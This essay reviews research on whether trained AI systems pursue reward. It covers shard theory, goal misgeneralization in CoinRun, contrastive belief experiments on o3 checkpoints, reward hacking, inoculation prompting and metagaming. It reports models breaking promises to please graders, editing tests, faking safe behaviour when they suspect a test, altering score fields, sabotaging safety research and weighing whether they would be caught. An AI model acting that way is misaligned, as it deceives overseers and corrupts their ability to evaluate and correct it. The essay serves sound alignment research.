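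These guarantees assume that the learner has tried everything, or has correct values for everything. No animal could meet the first condition, because trying every action would soon kill it. Policy-gradient learning gives a more realistic result. Suppose the drug has a reward of 100, everything else has a reward of 0, α is 0.1, and a person has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the drug at each decision. Over 10,000 decisions, there is about a 1% chance that she ever takes it. If she does, her chance of taking it at the next decision rises to about 2%, and if she takes it again, to more than 99%. People get addicted more slowly than this, but the same learning rule produces both the long avoidance and the sudden addiction. Turner advises keeping cocaine away from children until they can foresee what addiction would do to them.

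Someone may turn down a drug she has never tried, even when a friend offers it and she knows it would feel wonderful. Her inexperience doesn't fully explain this. Turner thinks she refuses because by then she has other values, such as caring about her dog, and she can see that an addict would neglect the dog. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a different explanation. He has never taken cocaine, and although he fully expects that it would give him intense feelings, he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it. He thinks the brain attaches a learned sense of good or bad to each idea, and that first-hand experience changes this sense far more than reading papers about dopamine does.

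These explanations have different implications for someone who is offered a drug that is intensely pleasant, lasts an hour, and has no after-effects. Her other values give her no reason to refuse, so she might well accept if only Turner's explanation applies. She could still be indifferent if Byrnes's does. Many people would probably be curious enough to try it, which suggests that they want to feel good to some degree, and that fear of what they would lose is a large part of why they refuse real drugs.

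### Systems that learn to track reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward. Model-based methods also learn or are given a model of the world, and they choose actions by predicting their results. A planner that picks whichever action it predicts will bring it the most reward would plainly be aiming at reward. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Turner agrees that AIXI would wirehead but doubts that real systems resemble it. In a footnote on his website, he suggests that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation is search through options as it runs.

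One critic argued that the claim fails even with this restriction, because a model-free method can train a network that tracks reward. In his example, a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained by REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it if someone later swaps the levers. But suppose the network has a memory, receives its recent rewards as input, and trains on many games in which the levers sometimes swap. After training, with its weights frozen, it will try the old lever a few times, get no reward, and switch to the other.

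Such a network behaves as though it were estimating the chance of a swap. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one. Starting from odds of 1 to 100 that a swap has just happened, four failures in a row raise the odds to 256 to 100, which favors changing levers. The update rule is the same multiplier as before, but the trained network now responds to reward as information about what to do.

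The critic is right that the update rule doesn't tell us what the network will represent. His example shows that reward matters to a network that can observe it and needs it to choose well. It doesn't show that the network would prefer reward to the lever game, because the network can't get one without the other. Language models now work on tasks where test results appear in their input, so in this respect they are more like the network with a memory than the trash robot.

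People also plan, and a neuroscientist who studied human decision-making told the critics that people do aim at reward but do it badly. He said people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they picture the family they would leave behind so vividly that the image outweighs the pleasures they would gain. If so, better reasoners should be more willing to enter the machine. That prediction could be tested, but he offered it as theory. Without a test, his account can explain any refusal of pleasure as a miscalculation.

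Turner calls hedonists the best remaining evidence that a trained mind can value reward for its own sake. He also thinks that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. But pleasure is liking, and the experiments on dopamine suggest that liking is separate from the signal that trains behaviour. A hedonist can notice the pleasure she pursues, but not her dopamine neurons firing. The rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation did pursue something closer to the signal. They still fit Turner's account, because the experimenters had wired the lever to the electrode and the rats had already felt the effect of pressing it.

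A bigger problem with using people as a model is that a network makes far more attempts. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the drug at each decision will probably never take it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs of thousands or millions of batches, each with many attempts. Over ten million attempts, something with a one-in-a-million chance each time has about a 99.995% chance of happening at least once, and the resulting update alters the one network that makes all the later attempts. It is as if a whole city shared a single brain and one resident tried heroin. Human restraint may depend a good deal on each person learning only from her own life.

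### Values as shards

Pope and Turner turned the pizza example into a general account of human values, which they call shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person whose reward circuits respond when a friend smiles. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke, and over time these form a friendship shard. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. At first the baby only grabs at a pouch within reach. Later it learns to move around to find one, and then to form an idea of where one might be when none is in sight. By then it has something like a goal and does some planning to reach it.

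A person has many shards, and those active at the same time compete or combine, so the theory predicts that people will be inconsistent. A student who scrolls on her phone in bed may have no urge to do so in the library, because years of learning have linked the urge to being in bed in the dark. The theory also explains why most people don't wirehead, that is, take over their own reward circuits. Their shards for friends, work or dogs give them no reason to do it, and weigh against it once they understand the consequences.

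The overview *Shard Theory* describes the theory as a research programme on how patterns of reinforcement shape the values of people and machines. Developers could then try to grow good values instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise. Turner sketched how one might train an AI to value diamonds by rewarding it for approaching them. A critic replied that this would produce a robot that steers towards diamonds and never learns to think. To make it think, the developers would have to add harder environments, whose rewards would encourage aims unrelated to diamonds. This seems a serious problem for anyone who wants a method for giving an AI chosen values, but it counts less against the theory as a description of people, whose values do seem to come from a mixture of rewards.

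### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory treats the mind as nearly a blank slate. Pope and Turner assume that most brain circuits start out more or less random and that genes supply only simple reward circuitry. Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. Miller says that political, religious and moral values are also somewhat heritable. He adds that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up the reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest, but for intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

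These figures are less damaging than they look, because genes can affect learned values by way of the reward circuits. Suppose that how much someone comes to value company is G + E, where G is the inherited strength of her response to a smile and E is her luck in the people she meets. If G and E are independent and vary equally, then

heritability = Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(E)] = 0.5

although she learned to value company entirely from experience. Heritability could also rise with age on this account. A child with a strong response to novelty has to follow her parents' routine, but at twenty-five she can book her own flights, so her surroundings come to reflect her genes.

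Miller has a better case against the idea that the brain is randomly wired, since brain-imaging studies find genetic influence on structure throughout the cortex. He also disputes one reason for assuming random wiring, Pope and Turner's argument that the genome can't make people fear death directly because it can't find the concept of death in a brain that hasn't learned it yet. Miller replies that the genome builds spines and retinas without having to locate them first. But a retina forms in the same place in everyone, whereas a learned concept probably doesn't. The results from the salt-starved rats suggest a compromise, in which genes supply a response to a bodily need and the brain connects it to whatever the animal has learned about levers.

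Byrnes draws a different lesson from twin studies. Identical twins raised in different families in the same country turn out about as similar as twins raised together, so upbringing seems to shape adult values less than parents suppose. If so, much depends on the innate reward function. Byrnes warns developers who hope to raise an AI like a child that no upbringing will rescue a system whose reward function is bad enough. He thinks every reward function published so far is that bad for a system as capable as a person.

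### A learner and its steering system

In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, Byrnes describes the brain as two systems. The neocortex builds a model of the world and makes plans. Older parts of the brain monitor it and send signals, including reward, that steer what it plans for. Someone who tries a new food and finds it delicious immediately has a new goal, and may cross town to a different grocery store to buy more. In the mesa-optimiser scenario of Hubinger and colleagues, training searches for an algorithm that may turn out to be a planner. In Byrnes's scenario, programmers write the learning and planning algorithm themselves and steer it while it learns, perhaps over a single very long run.

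A learner that understands how it is being steered can stop the steering from working. Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful alien designed people to take a certain drug and gave them a brain that makes the drug a goal as soon as they taste it. The design fails on people who have heard about addiction and never try the drug, which is how many people treat cigarettes. A system that avoids experiences that would corrupt its good aims is doing what its developers would want, but a system with bad aims can also avoid the experiences that would correct them.

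Byrnes invents a designer called Ev to compare people with AI without treating evolution as a training process. Ev sets out, a hundred thousand years ago, to build humans who will leave many descendants. She writes a learning algorithm for their brains and a reward function that includes pain for injuries and pleasure for eating sweet food when hungry. She has a sensible reason for each part of the reward function. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts some settings, and leaves them alone. When she returns, they care about horoscopes and tattoos, and they explore imaginary worlds on a screen without leaving the house. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them.

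Ev stands for AI developers, and her story avoids some of Pope's objections to the comparison with evolution. She has intentions and designs the reward, which corrects each brain throughout its life. She is still surprised, because people invented things she had not thought of when she wrote the reward. Pope says developers can avoid mistakes like hers with ice cream by rewarding the right things, but Ev could have done so only by foreseeing ice cream or by coming back to check. The story therefore supports Byrnes's worry about systems that will act and invent without detailed human approval. It gives much less reason to worry about systems whose developers revise the reward every month.

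Byrnes expects such a system to have a weak wireheading drive, meaning that it would like a higher reward signal, other things being equal, roughly as humans wish to feel good. He does not expect a strong drive, which would make it willing to do anything for the signal. He thinks a strong drive is easy to avoid because the system only needs to have learned once that something other than reward is good. One such lesson seems insufficient, because the system would then value something besides reward but could still value reward a thousand times more than everything else.

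Byrnes points out that a wireheading machine can be dangerous, though people tend to picture it as harmless, like someone lying on a sofa in a drug haze. If the system simply sets its reward to the maximum, its operators will notice and repair it, so a capable system would plan ahead and first make sure that nobody could interfere.

### Too much correction and too little

In 2025 Byrnes reframed the problem as a question of how long the reward should keep correcting a system's desires. If correction never stops, the desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. A system rewarded for human approval might learn to get it by kidnapping people's families. No one knows how to write a reward function without such mistakes, so designers may be tempted to stop the correction once the system's desires look good.

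Stopping has its own dangers. The desires that become permanent will depend partly on accidents, such as what the system happened to learn first, and they may have been wrong from the start. Byrnes suspects that a system punished for misleading people would learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead", because people get annoyed only when they notice. Even a good desire can change in meaning. If developers make a wish for "human flourishing" permanent, the system will later face possibilities that fit some of what it associates with those words but not the rest.

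To judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing, a person imagines it and notices how she feels, and she can consult her innate reactions this way each time. An AI system has no such reactions unless someone builds them in, and Byrnes thinks people underrate this problem because words like "flourishing" seem so clear to them. One reader objected that Claude Opus 4, a language model from 2025, already extends human moral judgement to new cases rather well, perhaps coming closer to Byrnes's considered view than most people would. Byrnes agreed that present language models are basically fine in this respect. He credits their imitation of human writing, and he expects its influence to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning.

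He had also hoped to learn from compassion, where correction seems to switch on and off. He hypothesized that a child learns what other people's suffering looks like while they are physically present, and that this learning pauses when they are absent. Hurting an absent friend would therefore not teach the child that absent friends don't matter. In July 2026 he added that he still believed this but no longer thought it central to why people are kind.

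### A learner that can read about its grader

People can't inspect their own reward circuits. Children love their friends for years before they hear of dopamine, and adults who have read about it still can't tell by introspection what their brains will reward. In 2022, Turner assumed that an AI would be equally ignorant early in training. When someone asked why the trash robot wouldn't start out thinking "putting trash away leads to reward", he replied that one might as well ask why it wouldn't start out thinking about the room's blue walls.

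Turner has since withdrawn that reply. Pretraining exposes a language model to text about rewards, graders and reward hacking before it receives any reward. The model can also reason about its grader, which is often as easy to understand as a set of tests for code. Turner now writes on TurnTrout that, by his theory, reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward or the grader once they exist. He adds that a model may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may act it out.

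By the average-change formula, how fast an approach spreads depends heavily on how often the model uses it at the start. Suppose that a model solves each task by working out either what the user wants or what the grader will reward. Both approaches earn 1 on 90% of tasks. On the other 10% the grader is mistaken and only the second approach earns 1, so its average advantage is 0.1. With α at 0.1, a model that starts out using the second approach on 5% of tasks will use it on half of them after roughly 2,500 attempts. A model that starts at one in a million would need about 100 million. If the grader never made a mistake, the advantage would be zero and training would not favour either approach. Real networks do not have a single switch between two kinds of thought, but a language model is much more likely to have the second kind than a child, whose chance is close to nil.

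A model can think about the grader without valuing reward for its own sake. If it writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, pursuing some other aim that reward would help, or wanting the reward itself. Turner therefore limits his claim to the last case. He says he made no prediction in his 2022 essay about reward hacking, which he calls specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to a set of tests.

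He considers true reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself. He would count himself wrong if a published result showed a system that, without being trained or told to maximise reward, tried to influence the reward signal itself and chose a higher signal over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. A model could fall well short of this threshold and still choose nearly all its actions based on what its grader will accept.

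## Controlled experiments on what trained systems pursue

Experimenters can seldom tell what a system is aiming at from its ordinary behaviour, but they can change its surroundings or its beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. If training leaves a system with aims about features of the world, as Turner expects, it should keep pursuing those features after they stop bringing reward. If it instead aims at the reward process, its behaviour should change with its beliefs about the grader. A system could also pursue features of the world in some situations and the reward process in others.

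### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

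An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the small difference. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in their own version of the experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent scored almost the same as before, so it was probably not steering by the coin.

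This experiment is the closest laboratory match to a human drive that persists after it stops serving its purpose. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But running right had always led to the coin, much as sex used to lead to children, so the reward could not favour one aim over the other. The same was true of the red doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined. When running right no longer led to the coin, nothing corrected the agent, because the researchers had stopped updating it.

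The agent was very small, though. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the network chose each move using only the current screen. Someone who uses contraception knows how sex leads to children, whereas nothing in this agent's input described rewards or graders. The result supports the view that trained systems pursue features of the world, but this agent could hardly have learned to pursue the reward process instead.

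Each level ends in a wall, so it isn't clear which feature the agent was pursuing. The training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, the actor kept moving it right, through the wall and past the place the critic rated highest. The two parts had learned different proxies, so no single proxy describes the whole system.

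To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare how well two kinds of explanation predict a path τ through the environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

p_agt averages over goals R that an agent might be pursuing, and p_dev averages over fixed rules d for reacting to observations. Each goal or rule has a prior weight η. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low in the new conditions but p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev. The researchers tested this on computer-generated paths across a grid. The calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that paths leading straight to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random. It becomes impractical in richer environments, so for the video games the researchers judged which goal best described the behaviour.

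Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A rough calculation suggests why so little variety can help. If an agent that ignores a moved coin still hits it 55% of the time, it loses an average of 4.5 points of the 10-point reward on those levels, or 0.09 points averaged over all levels. Training can act on that loss even though it is less than 1% of the reward, but an agent that ignores the coin loses nothing when the coin is always at the end.

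More varied training did not always remove the reliance on a proxy so quickly. In a maze game, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to use the corner as a proxy for the cheese. When the researchers instead trained with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent still used the proxy until the region was quite large.

Another game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. People who keep accumulating money they have no plans to spend may be doing something similar.

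### When the system can see its reward

Letting a system see its reward allows a stronger test of whether it aims at reward. One of the agents that Shah and colleagues studied had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it received its recent rewards as input. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers then gave it a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed this partner too, despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

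The agent had the information it needed to notice the mistake, so this result is stronger evidence than CoinRun that trained systems aim at features of the world. But the agent had never trained with a misleading partner, and it had been separately trained to predict where its partner was, which may have encouraged it to follow. Unlike the network that learned to switch levers when its rewards stopped, this agent had little need to use reward as information, because following had always worked.

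In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

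Size alone doesn't prevent such errors. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before calculating an answer. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The model had learned from examples in its prompt, without any reward. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to produce the failure, so the cases show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

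### Separating the grader from the developer

A language model learns about graders from its training text, so unlike the CoinRun agent, it could aim at the reward process. Ordinary testing will not reveal whether it does. If a user asks for a bug fix and the grader runs sound tests, an aligned model fixes the bug to give the user working code, while a reward-seeking model fixes it to pass the tests. Both write the same code, so further training on such tasks rewards them equally.

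Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its aims.

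The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one case, a model received a request for a random odd number, next to some stray data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4. But capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so it looked loyal for exactly the wrong reason. (Højmark and colleagues say that they hand-picked these examples.)

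They therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook passages that took some claim about the grader for granted. The documents described what the grader and other parties wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

Teaching a model one belief about the grader is not enough to show what the model pursues. If it learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts that style, it may have done so because it inferred that users like the style too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that European law required a style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

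To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on documents in which the grader and another party favor opposite behaviors, and swapped the two preferences between copies. One version concerns honesty and uses a test called Broken Promises Coding, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The first copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the second learns the reverse.

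| What the model follows | First copy | Second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it | +100 points |
| OpenAI's leadership | Keeps the promise | Breaks it | −100 points |
| Its own aims, whatever either party wants | Same as second copy | Same as first copy | 0 |

A model that aims at features of the world, such as keeping its word or getting code to run, belongs in the last row. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, write the measure as

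grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a behaviour and ¬f is its opposite. The first term is how often the model does f when it believes that the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers ¬f. The second term is how often it does f when it believes that G prefers ¬f and D prefers f.

### What the o3 checkpoints did

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They used checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. The table shows the share of about 300 attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

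| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages as logit(first rate) − logit(second rate), where logit(R) = ln[R / (1 − R)]. Højmark and colleagues prefer log-odds for most comparisons because percentages leave little room for movement near 0 or 100. The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one.

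To interpret these figures with a simple model, suppose a checkpoint follows the grader in a share g of attempts, follows the leadership in a share d, and breaks the promise regardless of either in a further share h. The first copy then breaks its promise in g + h of attempts and the second in d + h, so the gap equals g − d. For the late checkpoint, d + h is only 0.09, so g must lie between 0.78 and 0.87. For the early one, g could be from 0.16 to 0.40. On these assumptions, the late checkpoint followed the grader in most attempts.

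In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's supposed view that breaking a commitment is a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answers usually earn approval when the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

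Højmark and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments on choices with no moral content, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a comparison, an invented European law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 coding tasks. The grader's average lead over each of the other parties grew during training. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, although they should also have grown if the later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents.

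These results suggest that the models aim at the reward process, which the experiments on small agents could not have detected. The models don't meet Turner's stricter condition for a reward optimiser, because they did not try to influence the reward signal itself. The effect grew clearly during training on short programming problems and on the promise task, but the evidence was mixed on longer coding exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, not as a general trait.

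### Limits and other explanations

Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Most of the effect came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty more salient, whichever party they said favoured it. That could lower both rates, but it doesn't easily explain why the late checkpoint's two copies broke their promises at such different rates.

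All the checkpoints came from one training run without safety training, so they may differ a good deal from a released model. There is little evidence on finished models, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which a commenter pointed out had already had safety training, also leaned towards the grader in this test. Most of the tasks were short, and in complicated ones the models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean that the model is not reward-seeking or that the fine-tuning did not work.

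They checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party each time on short programming problems, but on the other three tasks the version trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible, but documents that happened to make the grader more persuasive would produce the same result. Such a bias would matter less when comparing early and late checkpoints, since both were given the same documents.

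Readers of the published work offered other explanations. One suggested that reinforcement learning may strengthen ideas about tests and examiners that a model has picked up from human text, or that the model may be acting out a stereotype of an AI trained by OpenAI. Both suggestions resemble Turner's recent view. The same reader wondered whether tasks that resemble schoolwork evoke the idea of being graded. These explanations mostly concern how reward-seeking might arise, and all are compatible with the measured gap. They do affect how a developer should respond to reward-seeking, since a stereotype picked up from text might call for different text, whereas a strategy that wins reward calls for better graders.

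Another, more direct challenge from the reader is that the models may have given little weight to the company leadership's strict policy on quotation marks because such a policy is odd. This could inflate the gap between the grader and the leadership. It is a weaker explanation for why the gap between the grader and users grew, since a user's preference for a coding style is quite believable. The reader also noted that the study observed only behaviour, not the models' internal workings, which might show whether a representation of the grader was driving the choice.

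Someone else asked whether the method works only because nobody has yet trained models to distrust such documents. Another participant conceded in reply that the method might not scale to more capable models, which may notice that the false claims don't fit with everything else they know.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and it doesn't require any thought about a grader. A model might learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped simply because this has always worked. Conversely, a reward-seeking model with a sound grader may do excellent, honest work. Still, a model that exploits many different flaws has probably learned something general about graders, so Højmark and colleagues expected such models to show a larger gap.

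They tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader. Both models had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. The table shows the grader gap for one choice of coding style, averaged over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
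| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader as well as a specific trick. The difference between the two models matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more. The small change in Kimi K2.5 is a warning that a model can learn to hack its tests without becoming strongly reward-seeking. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader, which may have less influence on a model from another company.

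Training environments can also contain flaws that nobody points out to the model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports experiments in four such environments. Language models often discovered the flaws by themselves. They learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, overstate their confidence in answers, copy text that raised an automatic score, and alter a score field they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, and in those cases a developer who monitored only that performance would not have noticed the problem.

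These tricks carried over to other environments only to a limited extent, which suggests that the models learned a mixture of strategies rather than one general drive for reward. Altering the score field is a simple form of wireheading, but a model could learn it as a habit, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right. Other models also learned the tricks after training on a hacking model's output. In several cases, tricks learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned by copying.

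### How the framing of training changes what spreads

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to misbehave more widely, for instance by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. The researchers largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, though not the hacking itself, by stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

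Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings in Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to cheat. They then put it in invented situations with no coding test to pass. In one, an assistant at a trading firm could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour in these situations rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in runs where the prompt described cheating as acceptable. But Jose and Stastny note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit from the prompt.

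One explanation for this pattern is that the reward strengthened whatever reasoning led to the cheating. If the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat while following instructions. Otherwise it has to act like a system that breaks rules for its own advantage, and this way of acting could carry over to other situations. Similarly, a trainee locksmith who opens a stranger's door because her instructor asked her to learns something different from one who opens it to steal. This explanation is more likely than an aim at reward or a narrow habit of cheating on tests, neither of which predicts the pattern very well. Framing a colleague doesn't help a model pass its coding tests, and a habit of ending a program early has no obvious use at a trading firm. The explanation is still an interpretation, because the scores don't measure how the model reasoned.

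Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection by fine-tuning the model, before the reward-hacking training, on about 56,000 invented documents in which reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended the view in debates, but the documents made the problem worse. After the model learned to cheat, its average misbehaviour scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the protective prompt.

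This affects how strong the evidence from the o3 experiments is, because they also relied on invented documents. Jose and Stastny found that such documents could create new associations, such as a link between reward hacking and an unrelated ethical view, but did badly at replacing old ones. The coding-style results are therefore more reliable in this respect than the promise results, because a grader's taste in quotation marks is a new idea for most models, while a grader's view of honesty may conflict with what a model has already learned. The documents clearly changed what the o3 checkpoints did, but it is uncertain whether they did so by changing beliefs.

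Even the protection from a prompt may be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes containing poison, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when the user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In a similar experiment, 20% of the training data was deliberately insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversations. The model behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when it had to format them as Python code.

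Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with inoculation prompting. The models behaved well on standard questions, but a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even if it had the opposite meaning. These experiments favour a mixture that depends on context, which can include superficial cues that developers are unlikely to test. But the experiments used fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers. When the researchers made the training more like reinforcement learning, by training a model on its own outputs or including written reasoning in the examples, the triggers generally had less effect but did not disappear.

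## Observations of frontier models in training, testing and use

Developers and outside evaluators also learn about models by watching them work, without setting up an experiment on their motives. In one test, a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training was told to answer questions without using code for the calculations. In its written reasoning, it considered whether anyone could tell if it broke the rule, concluded that the code it ran would be visible, and decided to obey, apparently because it thought it might get caught.

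*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this kind of thinking metagaming. In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the situation its task describes, whether in training, testing or use. It can do this even if it is wrong about who is checking or unsure whether the task is a test. A model can also metagame without changing what it does, so Højmark and colleagues needed a causal test to find out whether o3's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior.

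### Metagaming in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked o3 through part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. The share of attempts in which o3 remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both. More recent training runs have shown a similar rise.

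In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so the model was not simply writing more. The rise also depended on what was at stake. The model talked more about evaluation as training went on when it was warned that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, but not when it was warned that a score below the threshold would. A verbal habit picked up in training would probably have appeared in both versions.

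In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it considered more theories about what earned reward as training went on, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training, and the researchers found no sign of the villainous character that some models adopt after learning to cheat. They regard metagaming as harmless in itself and useful for many tasks, so they think heavy reinforcement learning may keep favouring it.

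Reward-seeking could also get a model through safety training, since a model that works out what the training rewards can do as well in it as one that cares about users. Results for the released o3 were mixed.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
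| Incentive to score badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

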